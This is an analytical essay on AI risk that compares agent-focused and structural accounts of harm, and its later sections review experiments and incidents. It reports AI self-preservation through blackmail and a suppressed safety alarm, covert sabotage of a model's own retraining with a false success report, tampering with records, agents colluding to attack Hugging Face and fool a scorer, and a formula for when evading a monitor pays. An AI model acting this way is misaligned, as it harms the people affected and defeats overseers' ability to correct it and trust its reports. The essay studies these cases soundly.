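A company can become less safe without a misaligned agent, for example by switching off its guardrail to save a profitable order. Richard Ngo, who listed six traits of goal-directed systems, also distinguished three ways AI could gain too much power over people. AI systems might seek power because it would help with their other goals, seek it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming for it, for instance because people gave it to them. Ngo largely set aside the last possibility because his subject was the deliberate behaviour of advanced AI.

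Most agent-centred analysis leaves out power that an AI system gains without seeking it. Instrumental convergence is about seeking power as a means, and the worry about learned drives is partly about seeking it as an end. Neither covers a company that lets a trading program control more and more of its money because the program trades well. The program may have no model of how its trades affect anyone. Many other harms don't involve AI gaining power at all.

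### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019 analysts usually sorted risks from AI into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes the situation people and states are in. All three kinds of harm can happen without a goal-directed AI.

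Deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, video or audio) are an example of misuse. A fraudster can use one to imitate a finance director's voice and tell a buyer to pay a false invoice. The fraudster has a goal, but the program only turns text into sound. In a typical accident, a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and collides with something. The car may count as an agent, but a face-recognition network with no goals can misread an image in much the same way.

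The main example of a structural harm involves nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI became good enough at analysing sensor data to locate a state's missiles and submarines, that state might feel in a crisis that it had to fire first or lose them, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The AI would have worked correctly, and the two sides might fight the resulting war without AI weapons.

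One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask what would have happened if one person had acted differently. An honest person in the fraudster's place would not have made the call, and a more careful engineer might have prevented the collision, but a different general would face the same pressure to fire first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risks to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

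An event that looks like an accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. An analyst who studied only whether the car was goal-directed would not have found out that the brake was off or why.

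The boundary between these categories is vague. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah said that calling a product failure an accident still lets us blame someone, as people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular party was at fault. By that standard the Uber crash was an accident, because particular people disabled the brake. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have no sharp boundary. The three labels are more useful as questions to ask about the same event than as separate categories.

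### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two scenarios, the first of which is a slow catastrophe that begins with AI making people much better at getting whatever they can measure. Suppose a purchasing department judges its suppliers by the share of deliveries that arrive on time. Steel takes ten days on average, suppliers promise it in nine, and 40 per cent of deliveries are on time. An AI system told to raise that figure could find faster suppliers, or it could get the existing ones to promise delivery in 20 days. With the longer promise, 99 per cent of deliveries might be on time even if the average delivery now took twelve days.

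Christiano worries that a whole society might lose the ability to notice problems, even ones like a late steel delivery that a buyer would now soon spot. In the comments under the post, he imagined developers training AI to do whatever would lead to videos that people rated as acceptable. He thought this could produce systems that did avoid killing people. But when things went wrong, the videos would still look fine, and people would have to understand facts beyond human comprehension to see the problem. They would lose control once their checks stopped showing whether they were getting what they wanted.

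Agents cause some of the harm in this scenario. Christiano was describing what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. Systems that keep finding new ways to raise a score when old ones stop working would count as agents under Kenton's test. However, they need not seek power, so an analyst who looked only for attempts to escape or resist shutdown could miss them. Power-seeking appears in the second scenario, where training favours patterns of behaviour that increase a system's influence.

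Carl Shulman, another participant, complained that the post left readers thinking that robot armies would never take over. A Vox article had summarised the first scenario as human irrelevance rather than extinction. Christiano agreed that some of his language was understated and that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last chance to prevent the disaster. He also thought people should worry about AI killing everyone only if training had given the AI goals that differed from the training objective, as in Hubinger's account of mesa-optimisers. So on his view the worst ending involves goal-directed agents, but people may have lost control before those agents act.

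Shulman also argued that the intermediate stage would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they could no longer undo such damage, they would eventually lose nearly all control over the future. This is a good reason to doubt that a society would spend decades in Christiano's first scenario, but a weaker reason to ignore the scenario, because people can repair only the damage they notice.

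### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a catastrophe with no single culprit. Companies begin to sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions, and managers soon let it run their staff directly. Less automated companies fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate without anyone else's input. Critch calls this network the production web.

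The web supplies people with cheap goods, which makes it hard to show a court that it is doing harm. Company boards can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the web's facilities are well defended and people depend on them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out.

Critch then gives versions of the story with different details but the same ending. In one, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate instead of losing their business to digital currencies. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who leads. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to continue in this way whoever performs each step.

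Competition keeps the production web growing. Suppose cautious firms have 90 per cent of a market and grow by 2 per cent a year, while heavily automated firms have the other 10 per cent and grow by 10 per cent a year. Even if no firm changes its policy, the automated firms will have slightly more than half the market after 30 years and about 91 per cent after 60. Persuading one automated firm to slow down would make little difference, because its rivals would take its customers, but a rule that equalised growth rates would stop the shift.

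Critch declines to call the process an agent because he thinks the label would confuse more than it helped. The process resembles one of Flint's optimising systems, since it reaches the same state from several starting points and despite interference. But the story also contains ordinary agents, the companies, which roughly aim to maximise production. Their true objectives lie in large, opaque networks that developers trained for productive business practices. People lose control when the companies can defend themselves and no longer need people.

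One critic asked why a company whose AI really did serve its shareholders would use its resources against their interests, since it could be just as automated and efficient as its competitors. If it wouldn't, then misaligned agents cause the disaster, and competition only speeds it up.

This objection is strong, but loyal agents can still produce a result that all their owners dislike. Suppose each of 100 companies can expand in a way that earns its own shareholders 5 but does 20 worth of damage to the water supply. If the damage falls equally on all 100 groups of shareholders, each group loses only 0.2 from its own company's expansion, so it gains 4.8 overall, whatever the other companies do. But if every company expands, each group gains 5 and loses 20, leaving it 15 worse off. The owners need an agreement to limit expansion, and aligning each company better with its own shareholders will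 not create one. Capable AI negotiators might make such an agreement easier to reach.

Critch's shorter story about a "flash war" depends even less on agents. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each promises to retaliate with full force if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and war follows whether a computer launches the missiles or human officers do so on the computer's advice. More reliable detectors would help, and so would a relationship that didn't rest on threats of annihilation.

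Critch regards agent-focused and agent-agnostic explanations as complementary, like chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. An agent-focused analyst would try to give every company's AI a strong preference against harming people, while an agent-agnostic analyst would try to reduce the competitive pressure on the companies. Critch concedes that nobody has yet worked out how much pressure is tolerable.

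### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a harm that barely involves misaligned agents. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work. As AI replaces that work, the institutions lose a reason to serve people, and this can happen even if every AI system does exactly what it is instructed to do.

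Wages pay for much of what people buy. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of the American economy had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, while consumer spending made up about 70 per cent. If companies replace most of their workers with AI, less money goes to households and more goes to whatever the automated companies buy. This may begin before AI can do the work, because people who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it.

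AI could also weaken a state's reasons to look after its citizens. A government that depends on their taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, and it needs soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. In countries that live on oil revenue, this dependence can be weaker, and rulers can often pay off important supporters and give less attention to everyone else. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing might need its population even less.

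Kulveit and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, taxing the profits from automation to pay everyone an income, would make citizens dependent on the state just as the state was becoming less dependent on them. They call this shifting the burden. Culture can't easily correct the other institutions either if AI produces most news and entertainment. Companies that profit from automation can also pay to influence voters and laws.

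People lose control of institutions once those institutions can run without human participation and people can no longer change their direction. This may not happen on any particular day. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little influence, while in the extreme one they can't afford food or land because automated industries outbid them. The companies and governments competing for profit and security are goal-directed actors. The AI systems may be agents too, but they don't have to be misaligned for this to happen. This is the clearest example of Ngo's third route to power.

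Critics have asked why people would tolerate being disempowered. A reader of *Gradual disempowerment* asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to end the arrangement. The interviewer Rob Wiblin raised a similar objection with one of the paper's co-authors, that if people own all the AI systems, the profits still belong to people. Ownership weakens the economic part of the argument, at least for those who own something. But property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so ownership would protect people only if the political part of the argument were wrong.

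*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such outcomes are about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or from a few people seizing extreme power. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might do a better job and even increase their effective control. That may be true of particular decisions, but it doesn't answer the worry about incentives, because an AI that faithfully serves a government will not necessarily serve the people under that government.

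The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas past technologies provoked movements, laws and conflicts that changed how people used them. Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money, and fear of advanced AI could likewise cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that pressure from the other institutions would wear it down. They don't say under what conditions resistance would succeed, so the probability of their scenario is very hard to estimate.

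### What risk catalogues count

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, gives a rough idea of how much of the discussion of AI risk concerns harm caused by people. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published documents, of which 1,480 had enough detail to classify by cause. They attributed 42 per cent to a decision or action by an AI system and 38 per cent to one by a human. The other 21 per cent arose from an interaction between the two or had no clear cause (the figures total 101 because of rounding). They classified 35 per cent of the risks as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, and intent was unspecified for the rest.

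These categories don't correspond to the difference between agents and other systems. Harm from a hiring program that ranks applicants unfairly can be classed as caused by AI even if the program pursues no goal. "Intentional" means that the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, but the goal may be a fraudster's rather than the AI's. So the 42 per cent is not the share of risks that come from goal-directed AI.

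The figures are an even weaker guide to severity, and Slattery and colleagues state that their database does not capture likelihood or severity. Each entry is a category or subcategory of risk taken from a document. If ten documents mention biased hiring, the database can gain ten entries. A document that divides privacy into six types can add six more, while one that mentions human extinction once adds one. The shares also depend on which documents the researchers include. In the first version, which MIT Sloan described as covering 777 risks from 43 documents, AI systems accounted for 51 per cent and humans for 34 per cent. The pattern is different again for reported incidents, about half of which the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* classes as intentional.

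For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate the severity of the repository's 24 types of risk. The experts did so over three rounds and could change their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The other three risks in the top five were weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The experts estimated that, if organisations carried on as usual, dangerous capabilities had a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and competition had a 16.6 per cent chance.

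AI pursuing its own goals was a separate category and did not make the top five. That is some evidence against an exclusive focus on agents, but the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes skills such as deception and hacking, whether a criminal or a misaligned system uses them. Any harm above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses also counted as catastrophic, so the scale could not distinguish a very expensive failure from the end of humanity. When the experts assumed that organisations had taken practical precautions, their estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 per cent for dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, but fell to 10 per cent or below for competition.

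### Is the broad class too wide to guide research?

Defenders of a narrow focus can accept that all these harms are real but still single out agents, because they expect the worst outcomes to come from systems that resist correction, not because agents cause the most harms. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) mainly warns about systems that do exactly what people ask, but it also illustrates the difference between causing harm and resisting correction. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move abnormally. The algorithms behind the "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices, did nothing to avoid such safeguards, but a more capable agent could learn to keep its trades just below the level that triggers a pause.

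They can also object that the class of all AI services has no common mechanism to study. A biased hiring program needs better data, while a voice generator that helps fraudsters may need limits on who can use it. It is hard to think of a discovery that would improve both, but a test for hidden goals might work on many different products. Wei Dai's complaint that "service" is a vague idea matters more here, because a researcher has to choose a particular experiment.

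Structural risk is hardly more specific. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend involving historians and social scientists and building international norms, which is sensible advice for a government but gives an engineer little to act on. The objection is correct about mechanisms inside AI systems, but analysts may still have a common method for studying the harms.

### Studying the whole operation

System-safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, weapons and other hazardous technology, starts from the harm. The analyst names a loss to prevent and the conditions that could lead to it, then lists every person, device and rule that prevents those conditions. For each one, the analyst asks how it could fail to act, act too late or act on false information. An accident can happen even when every component meets its specification.

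For the Uber car, the dangerous condition is moving towards a person without braking. The driving software, the emergency brake and the managers who approve road tests all help to prevent it. An analyst who checked each of these before the crash would have asked what replaced the emergency brake while it was off. This question applies whether or not the software is goal-directed, and an analyst could equally ask it about the safeguards in a hospital that uses AI to read scans. In each case the analyst looks for a missing or defeated control, so the same method can cover a broad class of systems even if they have little else in common.

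Critch draws on this tradition when he cites Charles Perrow's work on tightly coupled systems, in which a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. He observes that people often patch such systems by coupling them even more tightly. He also agrees with the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that AI developers should learn from high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents. The routines of these organisations are examples of beneficial agent-agnostic processes.

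*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies similar thinking to organisations that run several AI agents together. Because researchers understand the behaviour of language models poorly, it recommends combining simulations, records of real use and deliberate attacks, and exposing the system to real consequences only in stages. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes a hazard that such an analysis could find but inspecting each agent separately could not. Agents with a shared weakness can all be wrong at once, as can a model and a critic copied from it, and the agents' supervisor may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

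The approach works best where somebody is in charge. A hospital can restore a missing check, but nobody runs the world economy or the relationship between two nuclear powers. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These measures would be useful warning signs, but no one has the authority to act on them globally.

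Goal-directed agents also make the analysis harder, because an agent that gains from bypassing a control may find a way to do so that the engineer did not list. Anyone who studies the whole operation therefore still has to find out whether any part of it is pursuing its own goal.

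## What have experiments and incidents shown?

People who favour a narrow focus expect capable AI systems to pursue unintended goals coherently. If they are right, a system that goes wrong should keep heading for the same outcome, try another route when someone blocks the first, and hide what it is doing if that helps. People who favour a broad focus expect much of the harm to come from errors, misuse and interactions among systems, with no AI system pursuing the bad outcome. Both could be right about different cases, so we need evidence of how common and how serious each kind of harm is.

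### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, covering 16 models from at least six developers. In the best-known scenario, a model read a fictional company's emails and learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, also described in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), an executive was trapped in a room running out of oxygen, and a model could let the executive die by suppressing the alarm. Most of the models did so in at least some runs.

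Anthropic's researchers deliberately made the models choose between failure and harm, and they called the second scenario "extremely contrived". The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often deployed agents would do such things.

The researchers also varied the model's apparent reasons to cause harm. In one version, they removed the goal conflict by telling the model that its replacement would have the same objectives. Models still blackmailed executives, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic study*. In another version, they removed the threat of replacement but kept the conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction, and all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time.

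Instrumental convergence doesn't explain the first of these results well. An agent that resists replacement only to protect its goal has little reason to resist a successor that will pursue the same goal. Some models wrote that they distrusted the successor's real intentions, which would be a reason to resist, but others simply wrote that self-preservation was critical, which looks more like a drive copied from human writing.

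Lawfare argued that the blackmail was best explained by the threat of replacement and the incentives it creates for a goal-seeking agent. *Teaching Claude Why*, later work by Anthropic researchers (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), suggests instead that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in its training text tend to behave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a similar scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. If this explanation is right, the model still pursues an outcome within the scenario, but that outcome depends on the role it is playing and might change with a different role.

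### What later models did

The original results describe models from 2025. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely on the same test. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models from nine developers on blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models misbehaved in at most 1 per cent of runs, even when told in the prompt that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 still misbehaved in 100 per cent of runs of the murder scenario.

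A model can score well on a well-known safety test and still behave badly in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios much like a blackmail test lowered the blackmail rate without improving behaviour on other tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better, although the model had no tools and took no actions in them.

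In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. In one simulation, an AI company planned to train a model in a way that would weaken its capacity for introspection. The company's research agent had objected, and its managers had overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the key data with zeros, so that the training had no effect, and reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs in total, but many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs.

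Another simulation tested misuse. The founder of a failing company asked an agent to help conceal a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The agents that altered the records were obeying the founder and serving his goal, so a test for disobedience alone would have missed the problem. In other runs, GPT-5.5 disobeyed the founder and warned the investors from his own laptop after he had told it to stop.

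The best evidence of goal-directedness came from a task with no tools at all. A model read a transcript in which another model had refused an instruction, and had to label the transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant". Lynch and colleagues changed only what the prompt said about how developers would use the labels:

| Stated use of the labels | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
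|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" discourages such refusals in future models | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" counts against a transcript instead | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The models chose differently when the consequences changed, even though the transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same. Kenton's test uses this kind of change to identify agents, and here it appeared in a product that most people would call a classifier. But when the researchers stated that even an ethical refusal counted as non-compliant, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 6.7 per cent. In most of the remaining calls it gave no valid label, usually because it declined to choose. Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels in the original version, but the comparison is unfair to Claude because the transcripts all involved refusals that Claude models tend to approve of.

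Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce striking failures, and ran the workplace simulations only 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test. The results establish that current models can pursue an outcome against instructions, sometimes covertly, but not how often this happens in real workplace use.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

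Most failures may be much less purposeful. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observed that fears about misalignment usually assume a "supercoherent" AI, whereas humans, the most intelligent animals, are a "hot mess" whose objectives keep changing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its errors into two parts:

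error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose a purchasing agent should order 100 tonnes of steel. If it orders 110 every time, its error is 10², or 100, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. If it orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half, the error is still 100, but the average is correct, so all the error comes from variance and the incoherence is 1. If it alternates between 100 and 120, bias and variance each contribute 100 to a total error of 200, so the incoherence is 0.5.

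Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance (inconsistency across repeated attempts). Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, although about as accurate. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

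The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were no more consistent than those of smaller models and sometimes less so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a surface, much as Flint's program approaches a square root. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several answers reduced variance, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as sending a payment.

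Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's measure, incoherence, is only a ratio: the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency. A model that rarely errs can therefore score close to 1 if its few errors are scattered, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. RobertM also argued that consistency stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments, and that results from such small models are not evidence about superintelligence.

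One of the paper's authors conceded in the comments on RobertM's post that the blog post accompanying the paper was sloppy and that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion. The author defended the finding about long tasks as extremely robust, and argued that measured trends were a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* also disputed the interpretation of that finding, on the grounds that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so the extra scatter may come from the questions rather than the models.

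The measure is also hard to apply to agents, because the result depends on what the analyst scores. Suppose a purchasing agent cuts costs by cancelling inspections on Monday and splitting orders on Tuesday. An analyst who scores its actions will find them inconsistent and miss the steady pursuit of lower costs that its spending would show. The measure would also miss a model that behaved well on every test and badly elsewhere, because there would be no errors to classify. The study is good evidence that many ordinary failures on long tasks are erratic, but weak evidence against hidden or flexible pursuit of a goal. Hägele and colleagues warn that badly chosen training objectives remain a danger, though they believed their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind.

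### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a practice target and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

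Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given these tasks were usually the first to look for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the required proof without doing the task. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the proof, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it, although OpenAI had not switched on this check. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

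In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because it might help the shared effort to cheat and because they were inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. At least one agent refused and called the activity malicious, in a passage that a reader highlighted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

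The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. A model's written reasoning may also not show why it acted. Even so, the incident is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because the agents attacked a real company and nobody had designed the situation to elicit an attack.

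The attack bears out much of what people who favor the narrow focus predict. The agents kept to one aim for days, tried new routes when old ones failed, gained access to systems they had no permission to use, and researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. But their aim was a passing score on a test. In the cases METR saw, the agents that sought to falsify records did so to fool the automated scorer, not people. The attack is therefore evidence that agents will seize resources as a means to a narrow end, but it doesn't show that they aimed to gain power or survive once the test was over.

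### One agent, the group or the training?

An analyst who tested each agent alone would have missed much of what happened. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached on its own. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed the work on. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the group information.

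Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little of their budget left, and told one that it no longer had any score to lose. An agent in that position could help the group while giving up almost nothing, so its help needn't be self-sacrifice, even if it looks that way.

Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process suggests testing how far the group had a direction of its own by looking at what happened when members dropped out. When the first main coordinator became less active, others took over, so the group could apparently survive the loss of one leader. It may not have been able to survive the loss of all of them. On 12 July many runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators that METR identified, and the attack died down. But the attack had also failed to produce the information the agents were trying to get, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused the decline.

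The training process may matter more than either. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, traced the behaviour to imitation of human text and to reinforcement learning. The Scientist AI proposal attributes learned agency to the same two sources. Reinforcement learning rewards models for giving correct answers, completing tasks and pleasing raters, and they keep behaving after training as if the rewards were still coming. Agents with overlapping goals have reason to communicate, so their cooperation needs no separate explanation. Bengio stresses that words such as "seek" are shorthand for observable behaviour and imply nothing about consciousness.

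Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives formally. Training favours breaking a safety rule whenever that earns more on average, after penalties, than obeying it. For example, suppose success earns 1 point, failure earns 0, and a monitor that catches a violation replaces the point with a penalty of 2. If cheating always works unless the monitor catches it, and d is the chance of being caught, then:

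average reward for cheating = (1 − d) × 1 − d × 2 = 1 − 3d

An agent that would succeed honestly 70 per cent of the time does better by cheating only if d, the chance of being caught, is below 10 per cent. If the task is impossible, an honest agent gets no reward, so cheating is the better choice whenever d is below a third. More training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers d. Baum adds that a model may learn to respect safety rules only in situations that resemble its safety training.

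This explanation fits the July attack well, but nobody has confirmed it. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although OpenAI has disclosed that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wants independent investigators to examine, among other questions, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

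Kutasov and colleagues considered whether rewards had encouraged the blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was what the model had learned from human text, which safety training had failed to override. The improvements they made before reinforcement learning were still present after it. Their explanation needn't conflict with Bengio's, because he also blames imitation. The two behaviours may also have different causes, since blackmail to avoid replacement is a familiar plot in fiction, whereas a multi-day effort to understand a scoring system looks much more like something an agent would learn from being scored.

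The unit of analysis affects what developers should fix. If the fault lies in the agent, they need better tests of its behaviour. If it lies in the group, they need stronger barriers between agents and someone to monitor the agents' shared channels. If it lies in training, none of these measures will remove the cause, and the next model may find another way to communicate. Removing impossible tasks would help in all three cases.

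### Harm from conversation

A chatbot with no tools can also do serious harm through sycophancy. Bengio writes that the consequences are sometimes tragic, because the model can amplify a person's raw emotions and false beliefs. For example, a user who suspects the neighbours of spying may need someone to question the idea, but the chatbot may offer further evidence for it instead.

Both sides can cite this case. The chatbot is not a deployed agent, which supports studying a broader class of systems, but its errors are consistent and may come from having learned to seek approval, which supports focusing on goals. An experimenter could investigate this by keeping the facts of a question fixed and changing only what the user seems to want to hear. If the model's answer changes to match, the model is at least sensitive to the user's wishes, though it might have learned a habit of agreement without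 representing the user's reaction at all.

The number of users matters as much as how the harm happens. If 100 million people use a chatbot and it seriously worsens the condition of one in 100,000, it harms 1,000 people. None of their conversations has to look like an attack, and the company may never learn of most of them. A developer can prevent such harm by changing how the model responds to people in distress, without first settling whether the model has a goal.

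### Counting incidents

*Scheming in the wild*, a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counts cases of AI misbehaviour outside the laboratory. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched publicly available material for real cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They argue that laboratory tests may produce behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), the study documented nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving people, including agents that deleted emails and files without permission.

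0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* reported that the Centre recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, nearly 94 per cent more than in June, and had tracked 1,664 in total by August.

These figures count published reports, not all incidents. Suppose the use of agents grows by 10 per cent in one month, and the share of incidents that people post about rises from 2 to 3.5 per cent because the subject is in the news. Reports would then rise by more than 90 per cent even if agents behaved as before. An expert quoted by Common Dreams gave another reason to expect more cases: exaggerated marketing leads people to use the technology for riskier tasks. To measure whether agents are becoming less reliable, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents attempt and how risky those tasks are.

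People are also more likely to report some harms than others. A programmer whose agent deletes a database knows what happened, has a log to show and may want to tell others about it. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program may never learn of the error, and someone drawn into a delusion by a chatbot is unlikely to report it. The Centre's project looks specifically for scheming and loss of control, so its total can't show whether agents cause more harm than other AI systems.

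A report that an agent disobeyed an instruction does not establish that it was pursuing a goal. An agent that deletes a user's emails might be clearing space to complete a task, or it might have lost track of an instruction to ask first. Rerunning the task many times would help distinguish these explanations, but a user whose emails were deleted is unlikely to do that.

A few cases are easier to interpret. Lynch and colleagues mention one in which a volunteer rejected an agent's proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to pressure him into reversing the decision. When its first attempt was blocked, it tried another way to get the change accepted, as a goal-directed agent would. This happened in public, and no researcher had set up the situation.

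### Predictions that leave no record

The simulations and the July attack bear out the narrow prediction that agents will sometimes pursue an unintended outcome past obstacles and safeguards. In each case the outcome was tied to a particular task or scenario. Researchers would have to follow the same system across many unrelated tasks, and check whether it kept favouring the same result, to find out whether models have aims that outlast a task. Even then, an agent that was waiting for a better opportunity could look harmless throughout.

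The evidence for the broad prediction has a similar gap. The fraud simulation shows that agents will assist misuse, the repeated trials show that many errors are erratic, and the message board shows that a group can do what its members can't do alone. But the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would never appear in an incident database, because a company that replaces another department with AI has had no accident to report.

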